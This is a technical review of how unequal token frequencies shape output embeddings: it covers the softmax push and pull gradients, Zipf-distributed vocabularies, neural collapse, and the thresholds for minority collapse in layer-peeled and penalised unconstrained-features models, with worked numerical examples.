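# Unequal token frequencies and the geometry of rare-token embeddings: minority collapse, embedding degeneration and their corrections

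## Predicting the next token as classification with very unequal classes

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and single bytes, all from a fixed vocabulary that has tens of thousands of entries in most current models. Predicting the next token is therefore a classification problem. Each vocabulary entry is a class, and each position in the training text is an example whose class is the token that comes next. The classes are very unequal in size. The word "the" may have hundreds of millions of examples in a corpus where an obscure fragment has a few thousand.

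Researchers have described two effects of this inequality on a model's last layer, which has a vector for each token. Theoretical work on image classifiers identified minority collapse, in which the vectors of all the rare classes merge into one. Work on language models identified representation degeneration, in which token vectors, especially those of rare tokens, crowd into a narrow cone. Both effects arise from the same output layer and the same gradient.

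### The output layer

Byte pair encoding is the dominant way to build a vocabulary. It merges the most frequent adjacent pair of characters in a corpus, then repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (*Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, 2025). GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's about 128,000. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 to roughly 250,000 entries. The difference in vocabulary size alone raised the total parameter count from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion.

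Given a context, meaning all the tokens so far, the network computes a vector h of d numbers, the context feature. The final weight matrix W has one row for each token. Row w_v is the output embedding of token v; papers on classification call it the classifier of class v. The dot product w_v · h is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_v = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

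The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Some models add a separate bias to each logit, but many language models don't. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, where t is the target, the token that actually came next. The loss is zero only if the model gave the target a probability of 1.

Two common features of training, weight decay and weight tying, matter later. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, so every step also shrinks them a little. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, point out that without this penalty, minimizing cross-entropy has no finite solution, because a classifier that already gets every training example right can always reduce its loss further by making its vectors longer. Weight tying uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the output. A tied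 embedding therefore receives gradients from both the input and the output, but most analyses of rare tokens cover only the output.

### The gradient on one output embedding

Written out, the loss at one position is −w_t · h + log Σ_u exp(w_u · h). Differentiate this with respect to w_v. The first term contributes −h if v is the target and nothing otherwise, while the second contributes p_v h whatever the target is. With y_v equal to 1 when v is the target and 0 when it is not, the gradient is

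(p_v − y_v) h

which is the form that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, take as their starting point. Over N positions with context features h_1 to h_N, the gradient on w_v is the average

(1/N) Σ_i (p_v,i − y_v,i) h_i

Gradient descent moves w_v against this gradient. Where v is the target, w_v moves towards the context feature by an amount proportional to 1 − p_v (the pull). At every other position, w_v moves away from the context feature by an amount proportional to p_v (the push).

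Turumtaev (2026), in *Stop Jostling*, gives the example of the song title "Don't Worry Be Happy" followed by the word "by", where the target is "Bobby", for Bobby McFerrin. The embedding of "Bobby" gets the pull. "Bob" gets a push, which makes sense because people often credit the song to Bob Marley. "Cat" also gets a push, though a much smaller one, even though the text is unrelated to cats. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, split the push on rare tokens into two parts, according to whether the target at that position is also rare.

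At any single position, the gradients on all the output embeddings sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The pull on the target's embedding in the direction of h therefore equals the total push on the other embeddings in the opposite direction. For a single token, the pulls and pushes need not cancel over the whole corpus, and their balance depends on how often the token is the target.

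### How unequal the classes are

Under Zipf's law, an empirical regularity of natural language, the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1. Suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follows this law with α = 1. The token of rank r then makes up a share 1/(rH) of the text, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000, about 11.4, so that the shares add up to 1. The most common token accounts for 8.8% of the text, the top 100 for about 45%, and the rarer half of the vocabulary for about 6%. The imbalance ratio, which is the number of examples in a frequent class divided by the number in a rare one, is 50,000 to 1 for the most and least common tokens. About 91% of the tokens are rarer than they would be if all tokens were equally common, so "rare token" in this literature can easily mean most of the vocabulary.

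Zipf's law was originally a claim about words, but it also fits tokens fairly well, at least the frequent ones. In experiments on film reviews, *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) shows that the exponent for token frequencies approaches 1 as byte pair encoding is applied repeatedly. In *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression*, Kalcher (2026) tokenized 100 megabytes of Wikipedia with a 100,000-token vocabulary from OpenAI and fitted an exponent of 1.04 over the top thousand ranks. About 71,000 of the tokens occurred in the text. For 71,000 tokens, the harmonic sum above predicts that the 128 most common make up 46% of the text, and he measured 45.7%.

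The formula fits rare tokens less well. It gives tokens beyond rank 16,384 about 13% of the same text, while Kalcher's measured shares leave them only about 7%. A steeper tail would explain this, and word counts provide some evidence for one. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) recounts that analyses of large corpora found an exponent near 1 for common words and closer to 2 for the rest. So the worked example probably understates how rare the rare tokens are. *TIDE* (2026) uses frequencies of 8.3 in a thousand for a common token and 8.3 in a billion for one that appears once in its corpus, a ratio of a million to one.

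In the 50,000-token example, the rarest token is the target about once in 570,000 positions. Suppose that training begins with all tokens equally probable, so that p_v is 1/50,000 everywhere. Averaged over the text, the coefficient of the push on that token is then about eleven times that of the pull, so early training mostly lowers the token's predicted probability. The push weakens as p_v falls. Kar (2026) notes in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that, under plain stochastic gradient descent, a token's logit stops drifting in expectation once its average predicted probability equals its frequency in the data. The total coefficients of pull and push are then equal, but the pull comes in one step with a coefficient close to 1, while the push is spread over more than half a million steps of about two millionths each. The pull is towards the few contexts that precede the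 token, and the push is away from a weighted average of all the others.

Turumtaev measured the push and pull gradients in a very small model, with 800,000 parameters and single characters as tokens. He simulated a minor language by giving the characters in 2% of the training sentences a separate set of 65 token IDs. For the 14 least frequent of those tokens, the push gradient was larger on average than the pull gradient and the gradient from the tied input side combined. The imbalance in the formula therefore also appears in an actual training run, though the proportions may differ in a model of normal size.

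### Neural collapse and the simplex frame

The theory of minority collapse grew out of a finding about the opposite case, classes of equal size. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, from three families of network on seven standard datasets, and cut the datasets down where necessary so that every class had the same number of examples. They kept training for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long past the point where the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In that late phase, which they call the terminal phase of training, four things happened together:

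1. The features of all examples in a class converged to the class mean.
2. The class means, after subtraction of their overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
3. The classifiers lined up with these centred class means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's decision came down to choosing the class whose mean lay nearest to the feature.

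They named the pattern neural collapse. Test accuracy and robustness to adversarial inputs improved during the same phase, and later work has tended to treat the geometry as an ideal.

The configuration in the second property is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex frame for short. It consists of K vectors of equal length in which every pair has cosine −1/(K−1), the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. To see why, take K vectors of length 1 whose pairwise cosines all equal c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1), with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. The vectors for two classes point in opposite directions, those for three lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and those for four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 50,000 classes the cosine would be −0.00002, so the vectors would be nearly perpendicular.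 The arrangement needs at least K − 1 dimensions.

### The unconstrained features model

Proving that a deep network ends up in a simplex frame is very hard, because the loss is nonconvex and all the layers interact. Theorists therefore cut the network off below its last layer. In the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed under that name, the feature of each training example is a free variable. Nothing computes it from an input. The optimiser adjusts the features and the classifiers directly:

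minimise over W and h_1, …, h_N: (1/N) Σ_i loss(W h_i, target_i)

Versions with cross-entropy also need to limit the size of W and the features. Fang and colleagues cap the average squared lengths of both and call the result the layer-peeled model. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses weight decay instead.

The model is justified because modern networks have so many parameters that they can produce almost any set of features on their training data, so little is lost by optimising the features directly. This gives theorists a problem they can solve. Mixon and colleagues, who used squared error instead of cross-entropy, ran gradient descent on a toy case of three classes with three examples each and saw neural collapse emerge. For cross-entropy with balanced classes, Zhu and colleagues proved that simplex frames are the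 only global minimisers and that at every other point where the gradient vanishes, some direction leads downhill, so an optimiser has no false minimum to get stuck in. Fang and colleagues derived minority collapse from the model before finding it in real image networks.

Mixon and colleagues concede that the model cannot generalise to new inputs, because its features exist only for the training examples. The model also assumes a network that can fit its data. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of this theory, counts a network as expressive enough for a dataset if it classifies every example correctly, which no language model can do on ordinary text.

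### Anisotropy

Work on language models usually describes the geometry of embeddings more coarsely, by their anisotropy. A set of vectors is isotropic if their directions are spread about evenly, and anisotropic otherwise. Anisotropy is commonly measured by the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors. For independent random directions in 768 dimensions, this average is near zero and the cosine of a single pair is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so an average of 0.3 over a whole vocabulary would be a very strong departure from isotropy.

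The calculation behind the simplex frame also applies here. If all K vectors are scaled to length 1 and their mean has length m, their average pairwise cosine is (Km² − 1)/(K − 1), which is practically m² for a large vocabulary. If m is 0.5, for example, the average cosine is 0.25. A displacement shared by all the embeddings is therefore enough to make them anisotropic, however well they are spread around their common centre. The simplex frame has a mean of zero and therefore the lowest possible average cosine.

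A second measure, used by Yu and colleagues and by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, among others, is the smallest value of Σ_v exp(w_v · a) divided by the largest, where a ranges over unit vectors along the principal directions of the embedding matrix. A value of 1 means the embeddings are isotropic, and a value near 0 means they are strongly anisotropic.

Both measures count each vocabulary entry once, regardless of how often it occurs in text. In the Zipf example, both tokens are rarer than average in about 83% of all pairs, so an average cosine over the vocabulary mostly reflects rare tokens.

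### How a vocabulary departs from the textbook setting

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears: balanced classes, no more classes than the feature dimension plus one, labels without noise, and training that continues beyond zero error. Language modelling violates all of them. The discussion above covers only the imbalance. The other three violations make it harder to apply results from image classifiers to language models, even though both use the same equations.

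Vocabularies are far larger than feature dimensions. Wu and Papyan trained language models on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories containing 29,233 distinct tokens, and their widest model had 1,024 dimensions. A simplex frame with one vector per token does not fit in that many dimensions. Once there are more than twice as many vectors as dimensions, some of them must form acute angles with each other. The closest substitute is to spread the class means as evenly as possible over a sphere, which Wu and Papyan call hyperspherical uniformity.

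A context also has several correct continuations. More than half of the TinyStories sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The best possible prediction therefore gives the comma a probability of 0.75, and the average loss at that position cannot fall below 0.56 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). At this optimum, individual examples still produce gradients, but these sum to zero. Three times out of four the comma's embedding receives a pull of 0.25h, and the fourth time a push of 0.75h. The unconstrained features model in its usual form does not capture this. It gives each occurrence of "Once upon a time" its own feature, one suited to the comma and another to whatever else came next, whereas a real network computes the same h from the same context every time.

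Most language models also train for no more than a few passes over their data, while the image classifiers in the neural-collapse experiments made hundreds. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report test losses between about 2.7 and 3.1 nats for models of 125 to 760 million parameters after standard training on 5 to 20 billion tokens. A loss of 2.7 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token is about 7%. Part of that loss comes from the ambiguity of language and would remain under any amount of training. Whatever its source, the loss means that the factor p_v − y_v is still large at many positions when training stops, whereas the theorems about neural collapse describe a state in which it has almost vanished.

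## How the classifiers of rare classes become identical

When all classes are the same size, the solution of the layer-peeled model is a simplex frame. Fang and colleagues changed only the class sizes and solved the model again. As the imbalance grew, the classifiers of the rare classes moved closer together, and beyond a certain point they became the same vector, which is called minority collapse. For any input, the network then gives all the rare classes equal probability, so it cannot tell them apart.

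### The layer-peeled model with two class sizes

Let class k have n_k examples, with N examples in all, and let h_{k,i} be the feature of the i-th example in class k. The layer-peeled model is then

minimise over W and all features: (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i loss(W h_{k,i}, k)

subject to (1/K) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W and (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_{k,i}‖² ≤ E_H

The two caps stand in for weight decay. E_W limits the last layer directly. E_H stands for the indirect limit that weight decay on the earlier layers places on the features, and its form is an assumption. Fang and colleagues support this form indirectly by showing that if the size of the features is measured with any power other than the square, the balanced model no longer produces neural collapse, which does occur in real networks.

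The loss averages over examples, whereas both caps average over classes. A class with ten examples can therefore take up as much of the cap on features as a class with ten thousand, although it contributes a thousandth as much to the loss.

The analysis of imbalance uses two class sizes: K_A frequent classes with n_A examples each, and K_B rare classes with n_B each. The imbalance ratio is R = n_A/n_B. Unequal sizes break the symmetry that gave the balanced problem its simple solution, and the product of W and h makes the problem nonconvex, so a numerical solver might stop at a local minimum that isn't global. A convex relaxation avoids this. Replacing the features of a class by their mean never raises the loss or the features' average squared length, so the problem reduces to K class means and K classifiers. The dot products among these 2K vectors form a 2K × 2K matrix X, with the logits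 among its entries and the squared lengths on its diagonal. The problem is convex in X, and the only other constraint is that X be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of dot products is.

If the features have at least 2K dimensions, the relaxation has the same minimum as the original problem, because any admissible X then corresponds to actual vectors. For ten classes, X is 20 by 20 regardless of the number of images, and a solver can find the global minimum for any ratio.

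### A finite threshold in the numbers, a limit in the proof

Fang and colleagues solved the relaxed problem for ten classes over a range of ratios R and recorded the average cosine between pairs of rare classifiers. The average starts at −1/9, the simplex value, and rises with R until it reaches 1 at some finite ratio R₀, then stays there. By then the rare classifiers also have about the same length, so they coincide, though the frequent classifiers can still be far apart. Tighter caps and fewer rare classes among the ten both lower R₀.

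They proved only that the difference between any two rare classifiers tends to zero as R goes to infinity, and left open whether the classifiers become exactly equal at a finite R.

The proof starts with the loss on the frequent classes alone. The rare classifiers still affect it, because they appear in the denominator of the softmax. Replacing them all with their mean w̄ never raises this denominator, because for any feature h the average of exp(w_k · h) over the rare classes is at least exp(w̄ · h). The replacement also uses less of the budget E_W. Fang and colleagues prove that a gap of size ε between two rare classifiers keeps the frequent-class loss above its minimum by at least some ε′ that does not depend on R. Only a lower loss on the rare examples can offset this increase, and those examples make up a fraction K_B n_B/N of the data. This fraction goes to zero as R grows, so for large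 enough R the reduction is too small to offset ε′.

The argument works for any gap, however small, but the required ratio may increase as the gap shrinks, so the argument gives a limit rather than a finite threshold.

### Minority collapse in image networks

To test the prediction, Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on two datasets of ten classes each, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They made three, five or seven classes frequent and the rest rare. They kept all the training images for each frequent class (6,000 in FashionMNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10) and 1/R of that number for each rare class. They trained for 350 passes through the data with cross-entropy, stochastic gradient descent and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

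The angles between rare classifiers fell to zero once the ratio R was large enough, and this happened at a lower ratio when more of the classes were frequent. On CIFAR-10 with seven frequent classes, raising the weight decay tenfold also made the VGG network collapse at a lower ratio. The layer-peeled model closely predicted the point of collapse for both settings, though the prediction relied partly on the trained networks, because E_W and E_H came from their measured weights.

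Some of these collapses needed very extreme data. With seven frequent classes, ResNet-18 reached a cosine of 1 at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves one and two images per rare class, respectively. The evidence on lengths is weaker than the curves for the angles, which cover finite ratios. The lengths of the rare classifiers had a relative standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, but these measurements are for R = ∞, where the rare classes have no training images. Their classifiers then receive only the push, and weight decay removes whatever differences remain from the random start.

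Collapse also prevents the network from fitting its training data, since identical classifiers cannot distinguish one rare class from another. The average training error is still small because rare examples make up so little of the set.

Fang and colleagues held the rare classes at six images each in FashionMNIST and five in CIFAR-10, and increased only the number of images in the frequent classes. Test accuracy on the rare classes was lower at R = 1,000 than at R = 1. In some runs it fell below 10%, the accuracy of uniform guessing over ten classes, because the networks assigned many rare images to frequent classes.

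### Oversampling

A common remedy for imbalance is to show the rare examples more often. If each rare example appears w times, the layer-peeled model behaves exactly as if every rare class had w·n_B examples. At w = R, the classes are balanced and all the angles between classifiers become equal. In real networks with R = 1,000, the angles between rare classifiers widened as w increased.

Test accuracy on FashionMNIST improved too, though by very different amounts:

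| Network | Frequent classes | Rare-class accuracy, no oversampling | Rare-class accuracy, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the benefit of oversampling. Fang and colleagues report the best test accuracy among rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a rate of 1 means no oversampling, so this way of choosing could hardly show a loss. The rate of 1,000, which restores balance, was never the best. The model concerns the geometry of the training data, and repeating six images a thousand times adds no new images.

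### The exact threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact point of merging in a closely related model. They replaced the caps with penalties and added a bias b:

minimise (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i loss(W h_{k,i} + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W, and ‖H‖² is the same sum for the features of all N examples. Apart from the bias, the loss depends only on the products of classifiers and features, which form a table Z with one row per class and one column per example. Many choices of W and H give the same table, and the smallest penalty among them is λ_Z times the nuclear norm of Z, with λ_Z = √(λ_W λ_H). The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, each of which measures the strength of one independent pattern in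 the table. The problem is convex when written in terms of Z.

For at least two frequent and two rare classes, and at least as many feature dimensions as classes, the solution depends on λ_Z as follows:

- Below √n_B/N, all classes have distinct predictions.
- Between √n_B/N and √n_A/N, the rare classes have merged and the frequent ones remain distinct.
- Above √n_A/N, all of Z is zero. Hong and Ling call this complete collapse.

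Within the middle range there are two kinds of solution. Near the lower end, the model can still identify a rare example as belonging to some rare class. Near the upper end it no longer can, and the logits of rare examples come from the bias alone. Hong and Ling could show that there is a single crossover between the two, but only for a model without biases.

They also showed that Zhu and colleagues' result, that the nonconvex problem has no false minima, still holds for unequal classes if there are more dimensions than classes.

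### Why rare distinctions go first

A short calculation recovers the threshold and explains the order in which classes merge. Suppose two rare classes have merged, so that the model gives them equal probabilities, p₁ = p₂. Now separate them slightly. On examples of the first class, raise the first logit by δ and lower the second by δ, and do the reverse on examples of the second class. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p − 1 for the target and p for any other class, so the loss on each of these examples changes by

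(p₁ − 1)δ − p₂δ = −δ

There are 2n_B such examples, so the average loss falls by 2n_Bδ/N. The change to the table is a pattern of 4n_B entries of size δ, and its single singular value is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2δ√n_B. It doesn't overlap with the patterns already in the merged table, so the penalty rises by the full 2λ_Zδ√n_B. Separating the classes pays only if

2n_Bδ/N > 2λ_Zδ√n_B, that is, if √n_B/N > λ_Z

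Since the problem is convex, a larger separation cannot pay if a small one doesn't.

The same calculation for two frequent classes gives √n_A/N. So as regularisation gets stronger, the penalty for distinguishing two classes first exceeds the reduction in loss when the classes are rare. The reduction in loss is proportional to the number of examples that use the distinction, but the penalty grows only with the square root of that number, because all those examples share one pair of classifiers.

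The size of the frequent classes affects this threshold only through N. Adding frequent examples reduces each rare example's weight in the average loss while the penalties stay the same, and adding more classes would have the same effect. The ratio R itself matters more in the model of Fang and colleagues, because their feature cap averages within each class. A penalty of that form gives n_B/N in place of √n_B/N, so whether a rare class stays distinct or merges depends on its share of the data. That share goes to zero as R grows. Under fixed caps, the effective penalty per unit of pattern approaches a positive value, because looser caps would always reduce the loss on the frequent classes. The share must therefore fall below this penalty at some finite R, as it did in their numerical solutions.

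### Worked cases and the trained network

With five frequent classes of 500 examples each and five rare classes of 100 each, N = 3,000. The rare classes should merge at λ_Z = √100/3,000 = 1/300, or about 0.0033, and all ten classes should collapse at λ_Z = √500/3,000, or about 0.0075.

Alternatively, fix λ_Z at 0.005 and n_B at 100, and let the frequent classes grow. Merging then requires √100/N ≤ 0.005, or N ≥ 2,000. The rare classes supply 500 of these examples, so the five frequent classes need 300 each. A ratio of three is enough, where Fang and colleagues needed thousands in some of their networks. The difference shows how much the threshold depends on regularisation. In general, for fixed λ_Z and n_B, merging occurs once

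R ≥ (1/K_A) · (1/(λ_Z √n_B) − K_B)

Hong and Ling tested these predictions on a ResNet-18 trained on parts of CIFAR-10 for 2,000 passes. To make the training resemble the theoretical model, they put an explicit penalty on the last-layer features and switched off ordinary weight decay.

| Frequent + rare classes | What varies | Predicted merging | Predicted complete collapse | Complete collapse in the network |
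|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | λ_Z (500 and 100 examples per class) | 0.0033 | 0.0075 | by 0.0069 |
| 3 + 7 | λ_Z (500 and 100 examples per class) | 0.0045 | 0.0102 | between 0.0086 and 0.0094 |
| 5 + 5 | n_A (λ_Z = 0.005, n_B = 100) | 300 | 1,392 | earlier than predicted |
| 3 + 7 | n_A (λ_Z = 0.005, n_B = 100) | 433 | 3,964 | earlier than predicted |

(In the first row, the text of the paper has 0.075 and 0.069 for complete collapse, evidently with the decimal point one place off.)

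The merging threshold matched the prediction in all four cases, but complete collapse always came earlier than predicted. The network also did not clearly reach the solution predicted for the upper part of the middle range, in which all logits are zero except those among frequent classes. With five classes of each kind and λ_Z = 0.0063, the logits of rare examples were practically zero, at about 10⁻⁷, but the logits of rare classes on frequent examples were still around 10⁻³.

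Hong and Ling attribute such gaps to the difference between optimising free features and optimising a deep network. Their training procedure may reflect this difference. They began with penalties ten times weaker because strong penalties could make the weights and features vanish at the start.

Under weaker regularisation and with three class sizes, the agreement was decent but not exact. The experiments used two VGG networks and a ResNet-18, with λ_Z at about 0.00003, far below the merging threshold. In the two runs examined in detail, the relative error in the mean predictions was about 4% for the run with milder imbalance and about 10% for the other. The biases were further off, by about 20% in the milder case.

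Hong and Ling also propose using the formula to choose how much to oversample. In the first case, with λ_Z at 0.004, the rare classes have merged. Showing each rare example twice raises n_B to 200 and N to 3,500, so the threshold becomes √200/3,500 = 0.00404, just high enough to separate them. Because the copies also increase N, the threshold in this case can't exceed √500/5,000, about 0.0045, which it reaches when the classes are perfectly balanced. If λ_Z is 0.005, only weaker regularisation will separate the rare classes.

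### When more data brings the symmetric frame back

Hong and Ling also prove that the effect of imbalance can vanish as a dataset grows, even if the imbalance ratio stays the same. If Nλ_Z is constant and below √n_B, and the bias penalty is not too weak, the solution approaches the simplex frame as N goes to infinity. They checked this with five frequent and five rare classes, a ratio of 2 and Nλ_Z = 0.1. As the frequent classes grew from 500 to 5,500 images, the cosines between mean prediction vectors moved towards −1/9 within the frequent group, within the rare group and between the two. Convergence is slow, with an error bound that shrinks like 1/log N, so going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million only halves the bound.

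Holding Nλ_Z constant is a strong condition, since it means weakening the regularisation in proportion to the data. If λ_Z itself stays constant, adding data has the opposite effect and can merge the rare classes. With 500 and 100 examples per class and λ_Z = 0.001, the rare classes are distinct, because the threshold is 0.0033. Making every class sixteen times larger lowers the threshold to √1,600/48,000, about 0.0008, so the rare classes merge although the ratio between class sizes is still five. More data helps the rare classes here only if λ_Z shrinks fast enough. The geometry at very small weight decay is a separate problem with its own literature.

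### Non-negative features and a threshold for each class

Many image networks end in a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so their last-layer features have no negative entries. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, added this restriction to the penalised model, left out the biases, and obtained a complete solution for any set of class sizes. As before, all features in a class equal the class mean. The means of different classes are perpendicular, and their lengths depend on the class sizes:

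‖h_k‖² = √((K−1)λ_W / (K λ_H n_k)) · M_k

M_k = log[(K−1) · (√n_k / (N λ_Z √((K−1)/K)) − 1)], or zero where this is negative or undefined

M_k is also the margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds every other logit. The classifier w_k is proportional to K√n_k h_k − Σ_m √n_m h_m, with the same constant for every class, so the classifiers sum to zero.

Class k keeps a nonzero feature only if

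n_k > N² λ_Z² K/(K−1)

All classes at or below this cutoff share one classifier. As regularisation increases, more classes come to share it, one size at a time from the smallest up, and the analysis doesn't require sorting them into two groups first. Solving the condition for λ_Z gives a threshold √((K−1)/K) times that of Hong and Ling, which is about 5% lower for ten classes. This threshold predicts complete collapse at 0.0071 and 0.0096 in the first two cases of the table. These values are closer to the ResNet results, as one might hope given that the network's features are non-negative, but still slightly too high.

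Merging is also more drastic in this model. The feature of a merged class is zero, so all its logits are zero and the model assigns equal probability to every class, including the frequent ones. The classifier that the merged classes share is nonzero and points directly away from the weighted sum of the surviving classes' features.

Since the formulas are explicit, they show how the classifiers approach the merging point. For five classes of 500 examples and five of 100, they give:

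| λ_Z | Cosine between rare classifiers | Cosine between frequent classifiers | Length of a frequent classifier relative to a rare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.15 | 1.6 |
| 0.002 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 1.8 |
| 0.003 | 0.35 | −0.17 | 2.8 |
| 0.0032 | 1 | −0.18 | 4.1 |

In a balanced dataset every cosine would be −0.11. Most of the change comes just before the threshold. At 95% of the critical value, the rare classifiers are still about 70 degrees apart. Dang and colleagues prove that two rare classifiers always form a smaller angle than two frequent ones, and that classifiers of larger classes are at least as long as those of smaller classes. Practitioners had already noticed this difference in length in trained networks, where it biases predictions towards frequent classes.

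Feature length does not consistently rise or fall with class size. In this example, the rare features are longer than the frequent ones at λ_Z = 0.001 but shorter at 0.003. In models trained with squared error, however, feature length falls as class size rises.

To test the geometry, Dang and colleagues trained a plain six-layer network, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 on unbalanced subsets of four image datasets. The distance between the measured and predicted arrangements became small during training, including on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. However, these runs barely test the merging threshold, because the smallest classes in the main CIFAR-10 experiment had 1,000 images, while the formula puts the cutoff at one image for two of the networks and ten for the third. The theorem also requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Language models usually have fewer feature dimensions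 than vocabulary tokens, and Dang and colleagues left that case to future work.

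## The geometry of imbalance when weight decay is very small

Below the merging threshold, rare classes keep distinct classifiers, but the threshold does not specify how those classifiers are arranged. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) derives the arrangement in the limit where weight decay goes to zero. In this limit, rare classifiers never merge at any finite imbalance ratio, but they can become almost parallel, which looks much like minority collapse if only angles are measured.

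### Logits that do not depend on the imbalance

Without weight decay, the vectors in the unconstrained features model grow forever, so only their directions can settle. For gradient descent with small steps, earlier work had tied these directions to a margin problem:

minimise ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖²

subject to w_y · h_i − w_c · h_i ≥ 1 for every example i, where y is its class and c is any other class

The problem is to find the shortest classifiers and features for which the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues solved it for the case where classes come in two sizes and features have at least K − 1 dimensions. At the solution, each example's logits are 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for every other class, so every margin is exactly 1. These logits equal the one-hot label (1 for the correct class, 0 elsewhere) minus 1/K, and they are the same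 at any imbalance ratio. The resulting geometry is called simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI).

Imbalance comes in when the table of logits Z splits into classifiers and features. Z has one column per example, so a frequent class contributes many copies of the same column. A singular value decomposition writes Z as a sum of independent patterns. Each pattern consists of a unit vector v over the classes, a unit vector u over the examples, and a strength σ, the singular value. The shortest W and H that multiply to Z each take a factor √σ of every pattern, so

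w_c · w_c′ = Σ_j σ_j v_j[c] v_j[c′]

and the dot products between features follow the same rule with u in place of v. For balanced classes all the singular values are equal, and the formula gives the simplex frame. Extra copies of some columns make the singular values unequal, which changes the lengths and angles.

### Three classes with R, 1 and 1 examples

The smallest case with a pair of rare classes shows what happens. The figures here are a calculation from the theorem, not a result in the paper. Class A has R examples, and classes B and C have one each. The table Z then has two patterns. One separates A from the rare pair, with class vector (−2, 1, 1)/√6 and strength

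s = √(1 + 2(R − 1)/3)

The other separates B from C, with class vector (0, 1, −1)/√2 and strength 1. In coordinates along these two patterns, the solution is

w_A = (−2√(s/6), 0), w_B = (√(s/6), 1/√2), w_C = (√(s/6), −1/√2)

h_A = (−2/√(6s), 0), h_B = (1/√(6s), 1/√2), h_C = (1/√(6s), −1/√2)

The logits come out right, because s cancels: w_B · h_B is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, while w_B · h_C and w_B · h_A are both −1/3. The cosine between the two rare classifiers is (s/6 − 1/2)/(s/6 + 1/2), or

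(s − 3)/(s + 3)

| R | s | Cosine between rare classifiers | Angle between them | Length of their shared component | Distance between them | Cosine between rare features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 120° | 0.41 | 1.41 | −0.5 |
| 13 | 3 | 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 0.46 | 62° | 1.17 | 1.41 | −0.92 |
| 10,000 | 81.7 | 0.93 | 22° | 3.69 | 1.41 | −0.992 |
| 1,000,000 | 816 | 0.993 | 7° | 11.7 | 1.41 | −0.999 |

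At unit margin, the distance between the rare classifiers stays at √2 regardless of the imbalance. The angle between them shrinks only because each classifier's component pointing away from the frequent class's feature gets longer. That component grows with the fourth root of R, so once the angle is small, R must increase 10,000-fold to reduce the angle to a tenth of its value.

The shared component grows because the penalty has a term for every example's feature but only one term for each classifier. Lengthening the classifiers along a pattern and shortening the features by the same factor leaves the logits unchanged. Along the pattern that separates A from the rest, this shortens R + 2 features and lengthens three classifiers, which lowers the penalty when R is large. The pattern that separates B from C involves two features and two classifiers, so the same exchange does not lower it.

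One can also check that no shorter solution exists. Give every margin that involves class A a weight of 1/(3s), and the two margins between B and C a weight of 1/2 − 1/(6s) each. These weights come from the singular vectors of Z in such a way that, for any table of logits, the weighted sum of the margins cannot exceed the table's nuclear norm. All the weights are positive and every margin must be at least 1, so the nuclear norm is at least the sum of the weights:

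(2R + 2)/(3s) + 1 − 1/(3s) = s + 1

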